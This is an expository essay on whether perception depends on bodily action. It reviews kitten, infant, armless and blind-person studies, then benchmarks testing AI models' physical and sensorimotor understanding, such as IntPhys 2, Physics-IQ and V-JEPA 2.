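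The test records which way a kitten steps, so it measures visually guided behaviour and doesn't show that the riders saw no depth. Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020) point out in *Where Is the Action in Perception?* that both kittens may have had the same visual experience, and the riders may simply not have learned which movements to make in response. *How we know what babies know* uses this experiment, among others, to show how hard it is to link behaviour to perception, which nobody can observe. Some researchers still conclude that the riders' perception itself was affected, as in *What Does Dorsal Cortex Contribute to Perception?* (2020), which describes their depth perception as abnormal.

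*Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) reviews how Held and Hein's group tested some simpler explanations. One was that riding made kittens generally reluctant to move in response to what they saw. To test this, the researchers let kittens use one eye while walking and the other while riding. The kittens avoided the drop and stretched out a leg towards an approaching surface when using the walking eye, but failed both tests when using the riding eye. A general reluctance would not explain this difference. In another experiment, kittens that rode first and walked later needed significantly more hours of practice to learn the leg movement than kittens that had always walked, so riding seems to have delayed later learning.

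*Animal Preparations to Assess Neurophysiological Effects of Bio-Dynamic Environments* (Hein, 1980), a report to the US Navy, describes experiments on eye movements. Hein cut the nerves that move one eye in four kittens reared in the dark, closed their other eye and let them live in the light. A year later they still could not steer round obstacles or aim a step by sight. In five other kittens the nerves grew back after about three months, and within a week or so of regaining eye movement the kittens could run an obstacle course without a collision. Cats that had grown up in the light before the operation kept their skills. Eye movements therefore seem to matter for learning these skills but not for using them.

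Bermejo and colleagues call a factor like this enabling, rather than constitutive, meaning that it is causally necessary for something to develop. Hein's results support an enabling role for eye movements.

Sending commands to the eye muscles may not be enough for an animal to learn to guide its movements by sight. In a preliminary test, Hein removed one eye from each of two dark-reared kittens and cut the nerve that signals the other eye's position to the brain. After two weeks in the light, the remaining eye moved normally, but neither kitten could guide its movements by sight. The kittens presumably still had an efference copy, the brain's copy of its commands to the muscles, but they had no feeling of where the eye was pointing with which to calibrate it.

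### Attention, or control?

The kitten experiment proved particularly hard to replicate. Richard Walk, who had devised the visual cliff with Eleanor Gibson, suspected that the riders had paid less attention to their surroundings. He and his colleagues raised some kittens that could not walk but could watch toy cars race round a track, and others that could start a go-cart by lifting their heads. Both groups later told the shallow side of the cliff from the deep side, but kittens with similar exposure to light and nothing to hold their attention did not.

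Attention could also explain the one-eye experiment, if kittens attended less whenever they rode. Walk's result is therefore good evidence that kittens don't need to walk to learn to avoid a drop. It is weaker evidence that they don't need to act at all, because his kittens could still move their heads and eyes, as Froese and Ortiz-Garin note. Together with Hein's operations, the kitten experiments suggest that walking is unnecessary but eye movements may be necessary, though the groups were small and the tests differed.

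Experiments with adults have tried to separate control over movement from the things that usually come with it, such as walking. In one of Held's studies, people wearing prisms learned to correct for the shifted view when they walked, but not when someone pushed them in a wheelchair. They also did not learn when they moved the wheelchair themselves, which gave them control without walking. Held's group concluded that people must practise the particular movement they need to correct. Bermejo and colleagues think that wheelchair drivers would eventually adapt too, and that experienced wheelchair users would do so faster.

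Froese and Ortiz-Garin tested whether people judge an object's width better when they control the movement used to sense it, keeping almost everything else the same. Two blindfolded people sat on opposite sides of a box, each holding a sensor that vibrated according to how far away an object was. Both sensors were fixed to one sliding bar, so when one person moved the bar, the other's hand moved the same way and felt the same vibrations. Each then judged which of two objects, 5 and 8 centimetres wide, was wider. With 35 pairs, the researchers found no evidence that the person moving the bar had an advantage.

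The result only weakly supports Briscoe's view that users of such devices need not control them, because several participants reported strategies that did not rely on perceiving space, and all the participants had a lifetime of moving their own hands.

Other work with adults does favour the action view. When a pattern of moving dots is ambiguous about depth, what people see depends on whether they move their own head or an experimenter moves it for them, even though the same pattern reaches the eye. According to Bermejo and colleagues, Mark Wexler also had people produce the same pattern by propelling themselves in a wheelchair, and they again saw something different. He concluded that the details of the motor command affect perceived depth. Followers of Gibson can reply that the command is one more source of information, but this accepts that people who move themselves have information that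 people who are moved lack.

### A carousel for mice

Attinger (2018), in *Visuomotor Coupling Shapes a Sensorimotor Circuit in Mouse Cortex*, looked in the brain for the effect that Held and Hein had found in behaviour. He and Bo Wang raised mice in the dark and gave them six two-hour sessions in virtual reality. Pairs of mice ran on balls in front of screens showing a corridor moving past. One mouse's running controlled both screens, so the other mouse saw the same images but could not affect them.

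The researchers then recorded from nerve cells in the part of the cortex that first processes signals from the eyes. Their model of what some of these cells compute resembles the comparison an animal makes with an efference copy:

response = movement predicted from running − movement seen

If a mouse runs at 20 centimetres a second and the corridor on its screen moves past at the same speed, the difference between the two speeds is 0. If the picture suddenly freezes, the difference is 20, and a cell that responds to the difference should fire. In the experiment, the picture froze for a second at random moments. Among mice that had controlled the screen, 38 per cent of the excitatory cells responded, compared with 20 per cent in the others. The mice that had not controlled it responded about as strongly to the same freeze when they stood still and watched a replay, so their cells did not seem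 to be comparing the picture with their running. After these mice had normal experience, their cells began to make this comparison.

The two groups responded similarly on average when running began and when the picture began to move, but their cortex combined the two signals differently. This supports the interpretation of the kitten experiment in which riders see much the same things as walkers but have not learned how their own movement relates to what they see.

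Froese and Ortiz-Garin point out that the mice without control were still free to run, but the corridor's movement was unrelated to their running. The mice therefore had 12 hours of evidence that running and seeing had nothing to do with each other. A cleaner test of whether control itself matters would use mice that were carried through the corridor without running, or mice whose legs moved in step with the film.

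### Infants before and after crawling

Researchers can't raise children in the dark, but they can compare infants who start to crawl at different ages. Most crawling infants avoid the deep side of the visual cliff, and Gibson and Walk took this as a sign that depth perception might be innate. Chicks, lambs and young goats, which can walk soon after birth, also avoid it. The test can't show what younger infants perceive, because an infant has to crawl to choose a side.

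*The role of locomotion in psychological development* (2013) argues that humans become wary of heights through experience of moving about. Mothers report that, for a period after starting to crawl, their infants would go straight over the edge of a bed or staircase if nobody stopped them. To include infants who could not yet crawl in their tests, Joseph Campos and colleagues lowered infants towards the glass of a visual cliff and measured their heart rate. Crawlers' hearts sped up over the deep side, a sign of fear, but the hearts of non-crawlers of the same age did not. Infants who could not crawl but had moved about in a wheeled baby walker responded like the crawlers.

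Infants perceive some depth well before this. They use motion first, then the difference between the two eyes' views, and only later the cues in a still picture. Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987) moved infants in a chair while an object moved with them, keeping the same position relative to them. The infants attended to it as they would to a moving object, which suggests that they had allowed for their own movement. Hofsten, Kellman and Putaansuu (1992) showed infants in a moving chair three rods, the middle one moving either with or against the chair's motion. The shift on the retina was the same size in both cases, but the infants noticed the difference.

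Although an adult or a motor moved the chair, these infants registered how the picture changed as their position changed. This is one of the sensorimotor contingencies that the action view says perceivers must know. The infants may have learned it from earlier movements of their own heads, or inherited it, but they did not need to crawl first. On this evidence, crawling adds knowledge of what a drop means for someone who might go over it.

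That knowledge also seems specific to how a child moves. Karen Adolph found that infants who had learned to avoid risky slopes and stairs as crawlers had to learn again when they began to walk. Eleanor Gibson described this kind of learning as discovering a surface's affordances, the actions it makes possible. A child who knew only how deep a drop was would still have to learn whether it could step down safely.

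Some children never walk or crawl, and their case is a stricter test. Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, often from infancy. *The Impact of Limited Previous Motor Experience on Action Possibility Judgments* (2023) reports a study of people who had the disease and little experience of moving, which asked them to predict how long movements would take. In movement research, the difficulty of reaching for a target usually depends on its distance D and width W:

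difficulty = log₂( 2D / W )

predicted time = a + b × difficulty

For a cup 8 centimetres wide and 32 centimetres away, the difficulty is log₂(64 / 8) = 3. At 64 centimetres it is 4. People who move normally take longer by roughly the same amount, b, for each added unit of difficulty. The participants with spinal muscular atrophy predicted a similar increase, and their b did not differ reliably from that of people without the disease. *The Impact of Limited Previous Motor Experience on Action Possibility Judgments* attributes this to an internal simulation of action that works even with limited experience. Many years of watching other people reach for things could also explain it, and the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

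### Recognising movements that one cannot make

When someone watches another person act, parts of the watcher's own motor system become active, as though preparing to make the same movement. Motor simulation theories hold that people understand others' actions through this internal imitation. People born without arms offer a direct test because they have never made an arm movement. According to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (2021), if they do as well as anyone else on a task, simulating arm movements isn't necessary for that task.

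Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, ran eight experiments with five people born with absent or severely shortened arms. Despite some variation between them, these people perceived, predicted, understood and remembered arm actions as efficiently as others did. Like other people, they tended to see a moving arm slightly ahead of where it really was, but only if an arm could comfortably reach that position. Researchers had considered this bias a sign of motor simulation, but these participants presumably had it because they had learned how arms bend by watching them.

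In a related study, *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task*, a man who had no hands and had never felt phantom ones judged whether drawings showed a left or a right hand. Most people take longer when it would be awkward to put their own hand in the position shown. So did he, and he was as fast and accurate as they were. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* (2020) reports similar evidence from people born with paralysed faces, some of whom recognised expressions normally. It calls this proof that vision alone can be enough to recognise expressions, but allows that these people might have developed unusually good vision to compensate.

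In 2023 Vannuscorps and Caramazza revised part of their conclusion in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*. They tested three more people, making eight in all, and compared the eight with 27 people with typical limbs. First, they showed clips of an actress miming actions such as playing a guitar, starting with a third of a second and adding a little more each time. Both groups needed just under a second of film to name the action. Then they showed an actor as only 12 moving dots at the head and main joints, a kind of display that multimodal models have misread when the figure is tilted. The results were as follows, out of 20 actions of each kind.

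| Display | People born without arms | People with typical limbs |
|---|---|---|
| Arm actions on ordinary video (average) | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| Arm actions as dots (median) | 10 | 14 |
| Other actions as dots (median) | 18 | 17 |

The figures for dot displays leave out the eighth participant, who also had no legs and did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action. Vannuscorps and Caramazza conclude that vision is enough to recognise familiar actions in clear view, and that imitation helps when the display is poor. Silently copying a movement may keep it in memory longer, giving the watcher more time to identify it. The effect fits earlier reports that people with paralysed limbs struggle with dot displays.

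The evidence for this second conclusion is moderate. The groups were small, the people born without arms varied a great deal, and three of the eight took the tests over a video link. People with arms also see their own arms from above all day, so the difference might come from people born without arms having seen fewer arm movements. Training a sighted observer on many more dot displays would help show whether extra viewing could remove the difference.

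People born without arms also have a lot of experience of using their bodies to act. Many reach and grasp with their feet, and a few in the 2023 group had short limbs or hands near the shoulder. In *Evidence for an effector-independent action system from people born without hands*, Liu, Vannuscorps and colleagues (2020) scanned people while they reached and grasped, some with their hands and some with their feet. Areas that directly control movement specialised in the body part that the person used, while several other areas responded to the type of action, whichever body part performed it. Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Constructs Human Tool-Using Abilities* reports that later work from the same group extended the finding to tool use. People who grasp cups with a foot may therefore already have much of what they need to understand a hand grasping one. These studies show that ordinary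 recognition doesn't require experience with a particular limb, but they don't settle whether it requires some experience of grasping.

### What blind people know about colour

People blind from birth can move but lack a sense. The philosopher John Locke thought they could not understand colour. *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, by Trott, describes studies since the 1980s that suggest otherwise. When blind people judge which colours are most alike, their answers often agree closely with those of sighted people, although they vary more from person to person.

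In 2021 Judy Kim and colleagues asked blind and sighted people what colour familiar things commonly are, and how likely two things of the same kind, picked at random, are to have the same colour. Sighted people agreed with each other more than blind people did about the common colours. On the second question the groups did not differ. Both said that two strawberries or two stop signs would probably match and that two pairs of trousers might not. They also gave similar reasons, such as growth and evolution for fruit, and visibility or taste for manufactured things.

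A blind person has to be told what colour a particular fruit is, because the colour is arbitrary, but can infer that two strawberries are the same colour from knowing what kind of thing a strawberry is. This may be why the blind and sighted groups differed on what colour things are but not on whether two things of the same kind match.

Nearly all the sighted participants said that polar bears' white fur hides them in snow, while some blind participants said that polar bears are black so that they can absorb heat in the cold. That answer is wrong about the fur, though the skin underneath is black, and it makes sense given what the speakers knew about the Arctic. Someone who only repeated what people usually say about polar bears would probably have said they are white. Kim and colleagues conclude that people use what they hear to build theories of why things are as they are, and contrast this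 with the text-analysis programs of the time. Trott reports similar results for animals' appearance and for verbs such as "glimmer", where the two groups' answers were often indistinguishable.

These results count against the claim that each person must sense a property to know about it. They don't show that words alone are enough, because, as Harnad argues, blind people have grounded many other words in their remaining senses. The tests also don't measure whether a blind person knows what red looks like, only whether they know which things are red and why.

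### Why none of these learners is quite like a model

Every one of these learners lacked one thing and kept many others.

| Learner | What was missing | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Kitten that rode | Walking in the light | Head and eye movements, and moving about in the dark |
| Kitten with one eye immobile and the other closed | Movement of the seeing eye | Walking, touch and balance |
| Infant who cannot yet crawl | Moving about alone | Kicking, reaching, looking around and being carried |
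| Person born without arms | Arm movements | Feet, eyes, speech and years of watching others |
| Person blind from birth | Sight | Touch, hearing, movement and conversation |
| Model trained only on recordings | Any movement of its own, touch and bodily needs | Pictures, sound and text made by others |

No human or animal case involves a complete absence of movement, and nobody could ethically create one. When a person or animal learns to perceive something without a particular sense or kind of movement, this therefore shows only that the missing ability is unnecessary for a creature that has the others.

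Evolution has also prepared people and animals to perceive. According to *The emergence of functional microcircuits in visual cortex* (2013), nerve cells in a young mouse's visual cortex respond selectively to particular features soon after its eyes open, and the connections between similar cells develop afterwards. The mouse's ancestors all moved, so a newborn that has hardly moved still benefits from their movement. An artificial neural network usually starts from random numbers instead. Training it on an enormous number of films might make up for this, but results from newborn animals can't establish that it does.

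Failures are just as hard to apply to neural networks. The riding kittens saw the same stripes for 126 hours at most, whereas a network can train on millions of different scenes. Walk's explanation would not apply to a network in the same way either, because ordinary training adjusts the network's weights on every example, whether or not anything interesting happens in it. The kittens also had to learn to place their own feet, which matters more for a robot than for a model that only describes films.

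## What models without bodies get right and wrong about the physical world

No person or animal lacks everything that a model trained only on recordings lacks, so researchers also test such models directly, on tasks that people find easy. A failure doesn't by itself show that a body is necessary, because the model may have trained on too little video, its image encoder may lose details, the captions may leave out what the test covers, or the test may be faulty. A success can also mislead, because people with bodies wrote the text the model trained on.

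### Rating words for smell, touch and movement

Psychologists measure what words mean to people by asking them, for example, how much they experience a flower by smelling it. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) describes the largest English collection of these ratings, the Lancaster norms. For the norms, 3,500 people rated 39,707 words for six senses, including the sense of the body's internal state, and for movements of five parts of the body.

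Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, gave four models the same instructions for about 4,442 words. They also used 829 people's ratings of seven qualities not tied to one sense or movement, such as how pleasant a thing is or how easy it is to picture. They compared the agreement between a model's ratings and a person's with the agreement between two people's ratings. The table shows the number of qualities on which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

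| Kind of quality | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not tied to one sense or movement (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Senses (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Movements of body parts (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 and Gemini trained on pictures as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM trained only on text. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for qualities closely related to vision, including touch. How closely a quality relates to vision explained about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement between these two models, and 26 per cent between Google's two. Training on pictures may be the reason, but the companies published little about training, and GPT-4 probably differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways. More or better text could have the same effect if people write most about what they can see. To settle this, researchers would need to compare two models that differ only in whether they trained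 on pictures.

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may rarely describe movements in writing, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. Training a model on many detailed written descriptions of movement would help decide between them. If its ratings then matched people's, that would suggest the poor results came from a lack of such descriptions.

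These were models from 2023 and 2024. In *The Grounding Gap* (May 2026), Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 qualities. The best model's correlation with human ratings was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the estimated ceiling for people was 0.87. Larger models did better. But only one of the 14 qualities concerned movement, so the study doesn't show that newer models have closed the gap Xu and colleagues found for movement.

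### What comes to mind unprompted

The same models did far worse when they had to produce the properties themselves. Chlapanis and colleagues repeated, with models, a study in which people had named whatever came to mind for abstract words. For "art", someone might mention a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The models listed four properties for each of 293 words, and a program sorted these into sensory or motor properties, feelings and internal states, social properties, and purely verbal associations.

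| | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|
| Estimated ceiling for people | 0.97 |
| Best of the 21 models | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.26 |

The models listed more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. They gave about as many sensory and motor properties as people, but often for different words. Larger models did no better, and the models' answers were much more similar to each other than to people's.

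Two of the obvious faults in the method don't explain this. The 293 words were translated from a German study, but a second study with its own words and categories gave nearly the same result, 0.37 against 0.92. A language model sorted the answers, but when two of the researchers sorted them by hand, the correlations rose by only about 0.01.

The gap could come from a lack of feelings, but it could also come from training that rewards predicting the next word, since words that often occur together are good predictions. Later training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, also seems to contribute, because versions without it were moderately closer to people. The models did have much of the relevant knowledge. On 93 words that appeared in both tasks, they reached 78 per cent of the human ceiling when rating and 32 per cent when listing. Features inside two of Google's Gemma 3 models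 tracked many of the human ratings, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.8.

A useful test would be to train a model further on diaries and other first-person accounts of emotion. If it then mentioned feelings for the same words as people do, it would have done so without needing feelings of its own.

### Questions that call for imagining a body

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining an experience. The questions ask, for example, which fruit has the roughest skin, whether frying or steaming fish is louder, and whether a person's elbows are above their hips when their hands are behind their back. They contain no pictures, so text-only models can take the same test. Seven graduate students provided the human baseline, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

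| Percentage correct | All questions | Vision | Hearing, touch, taste and smell |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.0 | 85.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.0 | 60.0 | 91.6 |
| GPT-4o | 68.5 | 59.5 | 91.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B (text and pictures) | 63.9 | 54.5 | 87.5 |
| Qwen2-72B (text only) | 62.3 | 52.8 | 86.3 |

Models with no sense of touch, taste or smell did as well as people on questions about those senses, or slightly better. They did worst on vision, the sense for which many of them had training data. Four vision models scored an average of only 2.3 percentage points higher than the text models they were built on.

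The hardest questions were about shapes, symbols and body positions, and some were too hard for any of the models to answer correctly. One question was how the distance between knee and hip changes when someone whips a leg. It stays about the same, because the thigh bone joins them, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered that it decreases. Another was which way the opening faces in the lower half of a figure 3. The correct answer is left, but the model answered up.

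Poor image encoding can't be the cause, because there were no images to encode. Yang and colleagues blame training on still pictures with captions, which rarely describe what happens when something is turned, folded or cut. Another possible explanation is that many of their visual questions involve imagining a change, while those about the other senses mostly involve comparing familiar things. Asking models questions such as how a soup would taste after half the water had boiled away would help distinguish the two explanations. If models failed those too, their difficulty would lie in working through a change, whichever sense it concerned.

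Yang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o Mini on questions from the benchmark, and its score rose from 58 to 79 per cent. On one set of colour questions it rose from 57 to 100 per cent, while people scored 66, so the model probably learned partly which answers the question writers preferred. After training, it still averaged 67 per cent on the three spatial sets, compared with 91 for people.

In a companion test, a model passed if, for example, its embedding for "sugarless" was closer to "unsweetened" than to "sugary". BERT, a text-only model from 2018, had the best overall score, 72 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. CLIP did best on visual words, with 75 per cent, so training on pictures helped there. Many errors came from words that look alike, as "sugarless" and "sugary" do, so these errors reflect spelling more than the lack of a body.

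### Pictures that a sentence implies

An older line of research tests whether models respond to details that a sentence implies but doesn't mention. A person who reads that a man hammered a nail into a wall responds faster to a picture of a horizontal nail than to one of a vertical nail. Many psychologists take this as evidence that readers understand a sentence by re-creating the experience it describes. Others reply that the words might bring to mind an image that plays no part in understanding.

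In *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024) adapted the test for ImageBind, a model that embeds text, images, sound and three other kinds of signal in the same space. They checked whether a sentence's embedding was closer to that of the matching picture or sound than to that of a mismatched one.

| Implied detail | Example | Did ImageBind favour the match? |
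|---|---|---|
| Shape | An eagle in its nest or in the sky | Yes |
| Colour | Coffee with or without milk | Yes |
| Orientation | A bat held high or swung | No |
| Size in view | A bottle in the fridge or at the far end of a counter | No |
| Loudness | A baby crying beside the listener or down the hall | No |

The last two details depend on how far the thing is from the person, so a learner with no position of its own might miss them. But training on captions could have the same result, because captions seldom mention how large an object appears in the picture. Jones and colleagues ran a further test that helps separate these possibilities, in which they described the detail explicitly and checked whether a model could match the description to the picture. If a model can't match "a horizontal nail" to a picture of one, its problem is connecting words with pictures rather than working out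 what the sentence implies.

A model with no body favoured the right shapes and colours, so readers could in principle do the same by association. Jones and colleagues also found that the models couldn't fully account for people's responses. ViLT, which mixes words and pictures from the start, predicted people's responses to shape better than CLIP despite training on far less data, so a model's shortcomings aren't always due to a lack of data.

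### Impossible events on film

Psychologists test infants by showing them possible and impossible events, such as a ball stopping at a wall or passing through it, and recording which they look at for longer. *IntPhys 2* (2025) applies this method to models. Its computer-made films come in possible and impossible versions, and they test whether a model expects objects to keep existing when hidden, keep their properties, move along unbroken paths and not pass through each other. Most of the models tested in 2025 scored about 50 per cent, the same as guessing, while people were nearly perfect. Meta's *Physical Reasoning from Video* leaderboard withholds the answers for 344 of the films, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by memorising them.

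Scores in 2026 were better, but still low. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained probes, the kind of classifier used on Othello-GPT, on three video generators and several other video networks. All scored between about 55 and 68 per cent. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, November 2026) reported 57.9 per cent for V-JEPA 2, a network from Meta that learns by predicting embeddings of missing parts of a video. A network that learns by filling in missing pixels scored 49.2 per cent, and simple statistics of colour and movement scored 50.0. The same kind of probe on V-JEPA 2 correctly identified whether and how someone had changed a film's colours 97.7 per cent of the time.

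Many studies treat a large prediction error as a sign that the network is surprised, instead of using a probe. Hristov and colleagues tested this approach with films of a ball falling towards a platform or a hole.

| | Ball stops at platform height | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Above a solid platform | Possible | Impossible |
| Above a hole | Impossible | Possible |

V-JEPA 2's average error was larger when the ball stopped, whether or not there was a platform to stop it. The network would therefore seem to understand support if tested only on the films with the hole, but not if tested only on those with the platform. With a fixed threshold for "impossible", it was right 81 per cent of the time over a hole and 27 per cent over a platform. In another experiment, with a smaller version of the network, replacing a film with a single repeated frame usually raised the error, although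 a still picture shows nothing impossible.

Some failures on such tests may therefore come from which of the network's layers researchers use. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) found that the middle layers of a V-JEPA 2 network gave better results than its final layers on an earlier test of impossible events. It suggests that the final layers serve the training task and need not preserve what the network has computed about each object.

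Other explanations also have some support. *Time-JEPA* (2026) tested an earlier V-JEPA network on 2,048 pairs of possible and impossible videos from another benchmark, GRASP. The network scored 50.7 per cent at first, 55.6 after further training on video, and 57.8 when that training also included physical measurements recorded over time, a kind of data that video leaves out. Both gains are small compared with the gap between the network and people.

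Image compression seems less important. The probes in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* scored at chance on the compressed video that generators take as input, but above chance on the generators' layers. The generators had no other source for the information the probes detected, so compression can't have removed all of it. Captions can't explain V-JEPA 2's difficulty, because that model learns from the video itself.

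As for missing action, *IntPhys* (2018), which introduced the original benchmark, suggested that putting the learner in an interactive version of the environment might help. The films alone can't show whether it would. For each explanation, the table gives a result that would favour it.

| Explanation | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Too little video | The same network's score keeps rising towards people's as it trains on more film |
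| Coarse image encoding | Errors disappear when the impossible event is larger or lasts longer |
| Caption-driven training | A network trained on captions improves when part of its training switches to predicting film |
| A faulty test or reading | Another way of reading the same network, with nothing retrained, gives a much higher score |
| Missing action | Adding the recorded actions to the same film helps more than adding the same amount of new film |

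Models can also succeed by using shortcuts. A network might learn that impossible films tend to contain more sudden changes. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) describes a related benchmark that guards against shortcuts by pairing two nearly identical videos with the same question but opposite answers. A model must get both right, so a cue that the two videos share doesn't help.

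### Continuing a real film

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, filmed 66 physical experiments from three angles. In one, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a row of dominoes. A generator receives the start of the film, or just one frame of it, and has to produce the next five seconds. The benchmark, Physics-IQ, then compares the result with what really happened, partly through the overlap between the areas where something moved:

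overlap = area that moved in both films / area that moved in either film

If the real and generated movements each cover 1,000 pixels and share 500, the overlap is 500 / 1,500, or about 0.33. Other measures are based on when and how much each area moved. The researchers filmed every experiment twice, and a score of 100 means a generated film is as close to the first take as the second take is. That level isn't a human baseline, because it isn't based on people's predictions.

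The best of the eight systems scored 29.5, and videos that looked realistic were no more likely to be physically correct than those that didn't. The systems tested were older video generators, including the original Sora and Runway Gen 3. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) reports that later generators are markedly better.

In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the benchmark itself. Of the 198 films used for scoring, 69 came with an unclear description and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. In one description, a tennis ball rolls out of a pipe towards a rubber duck, but the ball's speed isn't given. A single frame doesn't show speed either, so even someone with perfect knowledge of physics couldn't have known whether the ball would reach the duck.

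They corrected these faults and retested six generators. xAI's Grok Imagine Video and HunyuanVideo 1.5 took the top two places, ahead of Wan 2.2, which had led under the old scoring. Cosmos3-N came fourth and OpenAI's Sora 2 fifth, each one place higher than before, and P-Video fell from fourth to last. Clearer descriptions helped every generator except Wan 2.2. They helped Sora 2 partly by stopping it from moving the camera. Removing the unrelated movement lowered every score. Sora 2 also did notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025, so a score for a commercial service may not stay accurate for long.

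A video generator may put a ball in the wrong place because it wasn't given the ball's speed or because it models physics poorly. Supplying the speed is an easy way to tell which. If the ball then moves correctly, the generator lacked only that fact about the scene. Thozhiyoor and colleagues' test with two falling balls similarly distinguished a wrong unit from wrong physics.

### Where things are and what they are for

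Models that answer questions about pictures and video have improved faster on some spatial tasks, such as identifying camera movement, than on others. *From Where Things Are to What They Are For* (May 2026) is a benchmark that covers both layout and the use of objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, 73.8, compared with 67.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its scores on the six parts ranged from 59.1 to 86.8. The leading models were good at mapping a space but weaker at reasoning about what the things in it do.

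That weakness came partly from lacking information that people had written down, since GPT-5 did much better when it could search the web and had enough time to reason. This makes the weakness less clear support for the action view than it seems, even though people learn what things are for by using them. With little reasoning, web search made GPT-5 worse at troubleshooting.

Other failures may come from the picture encoder or the training data. *SpatialMind* (2026) adds geometric information about the scene to a multimodal model at several levels of detail. The model did well overall on six spatial benchmarks, but the additions helped little with two-dimensional tasks such as jigsaws and recognising artistic styles. We would expect this pattern if ordinary encoders lose depth information in particular.

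Reasoning at length in words does not generally make models better at spatial tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (2026) used 13 spatial benchmarks to test openly released models that had been trained to reason about images. These models did not generally outperform the model they were built from, perhaps because many of the usual tests for such models are mostly mathematics.

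Epoch AI's *VPCT* could help separate errors in seeing from errors in predicting. Each of its 100 problems is a drawing of a ball above some ramps and three buckets, and the task is to say which bucket the ball will land in. Three volunteers got every one right. Researchers could give a model the same problems as written coordinates. A model that succeeded with the coordinates but failed with the drawings would have a problem with pictures, while failing both would suggest that it couldn't work out how the ball moves.

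### Successes that may rest on text

A model can score well on questions about the physical world by drawing on what it has read. *More Than Seeing* (2026) uses text-only tests of spatial reasoning to judge a method of training on pictures. It warns that one of these tests, a set of 548 questions about everyday physical tasks, measures knowledge of materials, support and how people use things rather than the ability to simulate physical events. Someone could answer many of these questions from a household manual. Reading probably also explains the high scores on touch, taste and smell in Yang and colleagues' benchmark.

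One control is to measure how well text alone predicts people's sensory and motor ratings of concepts. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) does this with simple word embeddings. It avoids large language models because they may have trained on pictures or on the test data itself. If a multimodal model predicts the ratings no better than these embeddings do, there is no reason to credit its training on pictures for its accuracy.

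Another control is to test models on unfamiliar combinations that text is unlikely to describe, such as dominoes with a duck in the way. This example works only if the model can't find the film online. A model that predicts the outcome correctly must be combining information about dominoes with information about obstacles, although it could have learned both from text.

Neither control shows whether pictures change how a model uses language. Mickus, Zosa and Paperno (2023) tested this more cleanly in *Grounded and Well-rounded*. They trained many small networks to write English captions for the same videos, giving some the video, some a Chinese caption and some another English caption. They then selected groups of networks with equal accuracy and counted how often two networks chose the same next word. In 88 per cent of comparisons, two networks with the same kind of input agreed more often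 than two with different kinds. If the kind of input made no difference, the figure would be 50 per cent.

The harder test used networks that had learned from both video and text but received only text when tested. The figure was 52 per cent. Training on video had changed how these networks handled language, but only slightly. Replacing the captions with questions about weight, grip and falling would show whether a model learns anything about the physical world from video that it can't learn from text.

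## What training on action adds

The lack of action data is only one of several possible reasons why models trained on recordings fail physical tests. To isolate its effect, researchers would have to train the same model with and without a record of actions. The training of V-JEPA 2, the Meta network that did little better than chance on videos of impossible events, came fairly close to this. The network trained for a long time on video alone, then briefly on video paired with a robot's movements.

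### A million hours of film and 62 hours of a robot arm

In the first stage of *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) collected more than a million hours of video, mostly from YouTube, and a million photographs. They trained an encoder network on this data by masked prediction, hiding blocks 16 pixels square and two frames deep, without giving it captions, commands or rewards.

The researchers trained small classifiers on the encoder's embeddings to find out what it had learned. One classifier identified what people were doing to objects in short clips with 75.3 per cent accuracy, against 55.4 per cent for the best image network they tested in the same way. Another received cooking videos that stopped one second before the next action and had to predict that action from 3,568 possibilities. Its first five guesses included the right answer 39.7 per cent of the time, compared with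 27.6 per cent for the best earlier system.

The researchers then froze the encoder so that the second stage of training couldn't change it. This stage used less than 62 hours of video from DROID, a collection in which people steer a Franka robot arm by remote control. The first stage had used more than 16,000 times as many hours of video.

1. Take a four-second clip at four frames a second. The frozen encoder turns each of the 16 frames into 256 embeddings.
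2. For each frame, look up the state of the robot's hand as seven numbers: three for position, three for orientation and one for how far the gripper is open. The position is measured from the robot's base.
3. Subtract each frame's seven numbers from the next frame's. The result is the action.
4. Give a new network, the predictor, the embeddings, hand states and actions so far, and have it predict the embeddings of the next frame. Training reduces the error over one step, and also over two steps, where the predictor has to build on its own first prediction.

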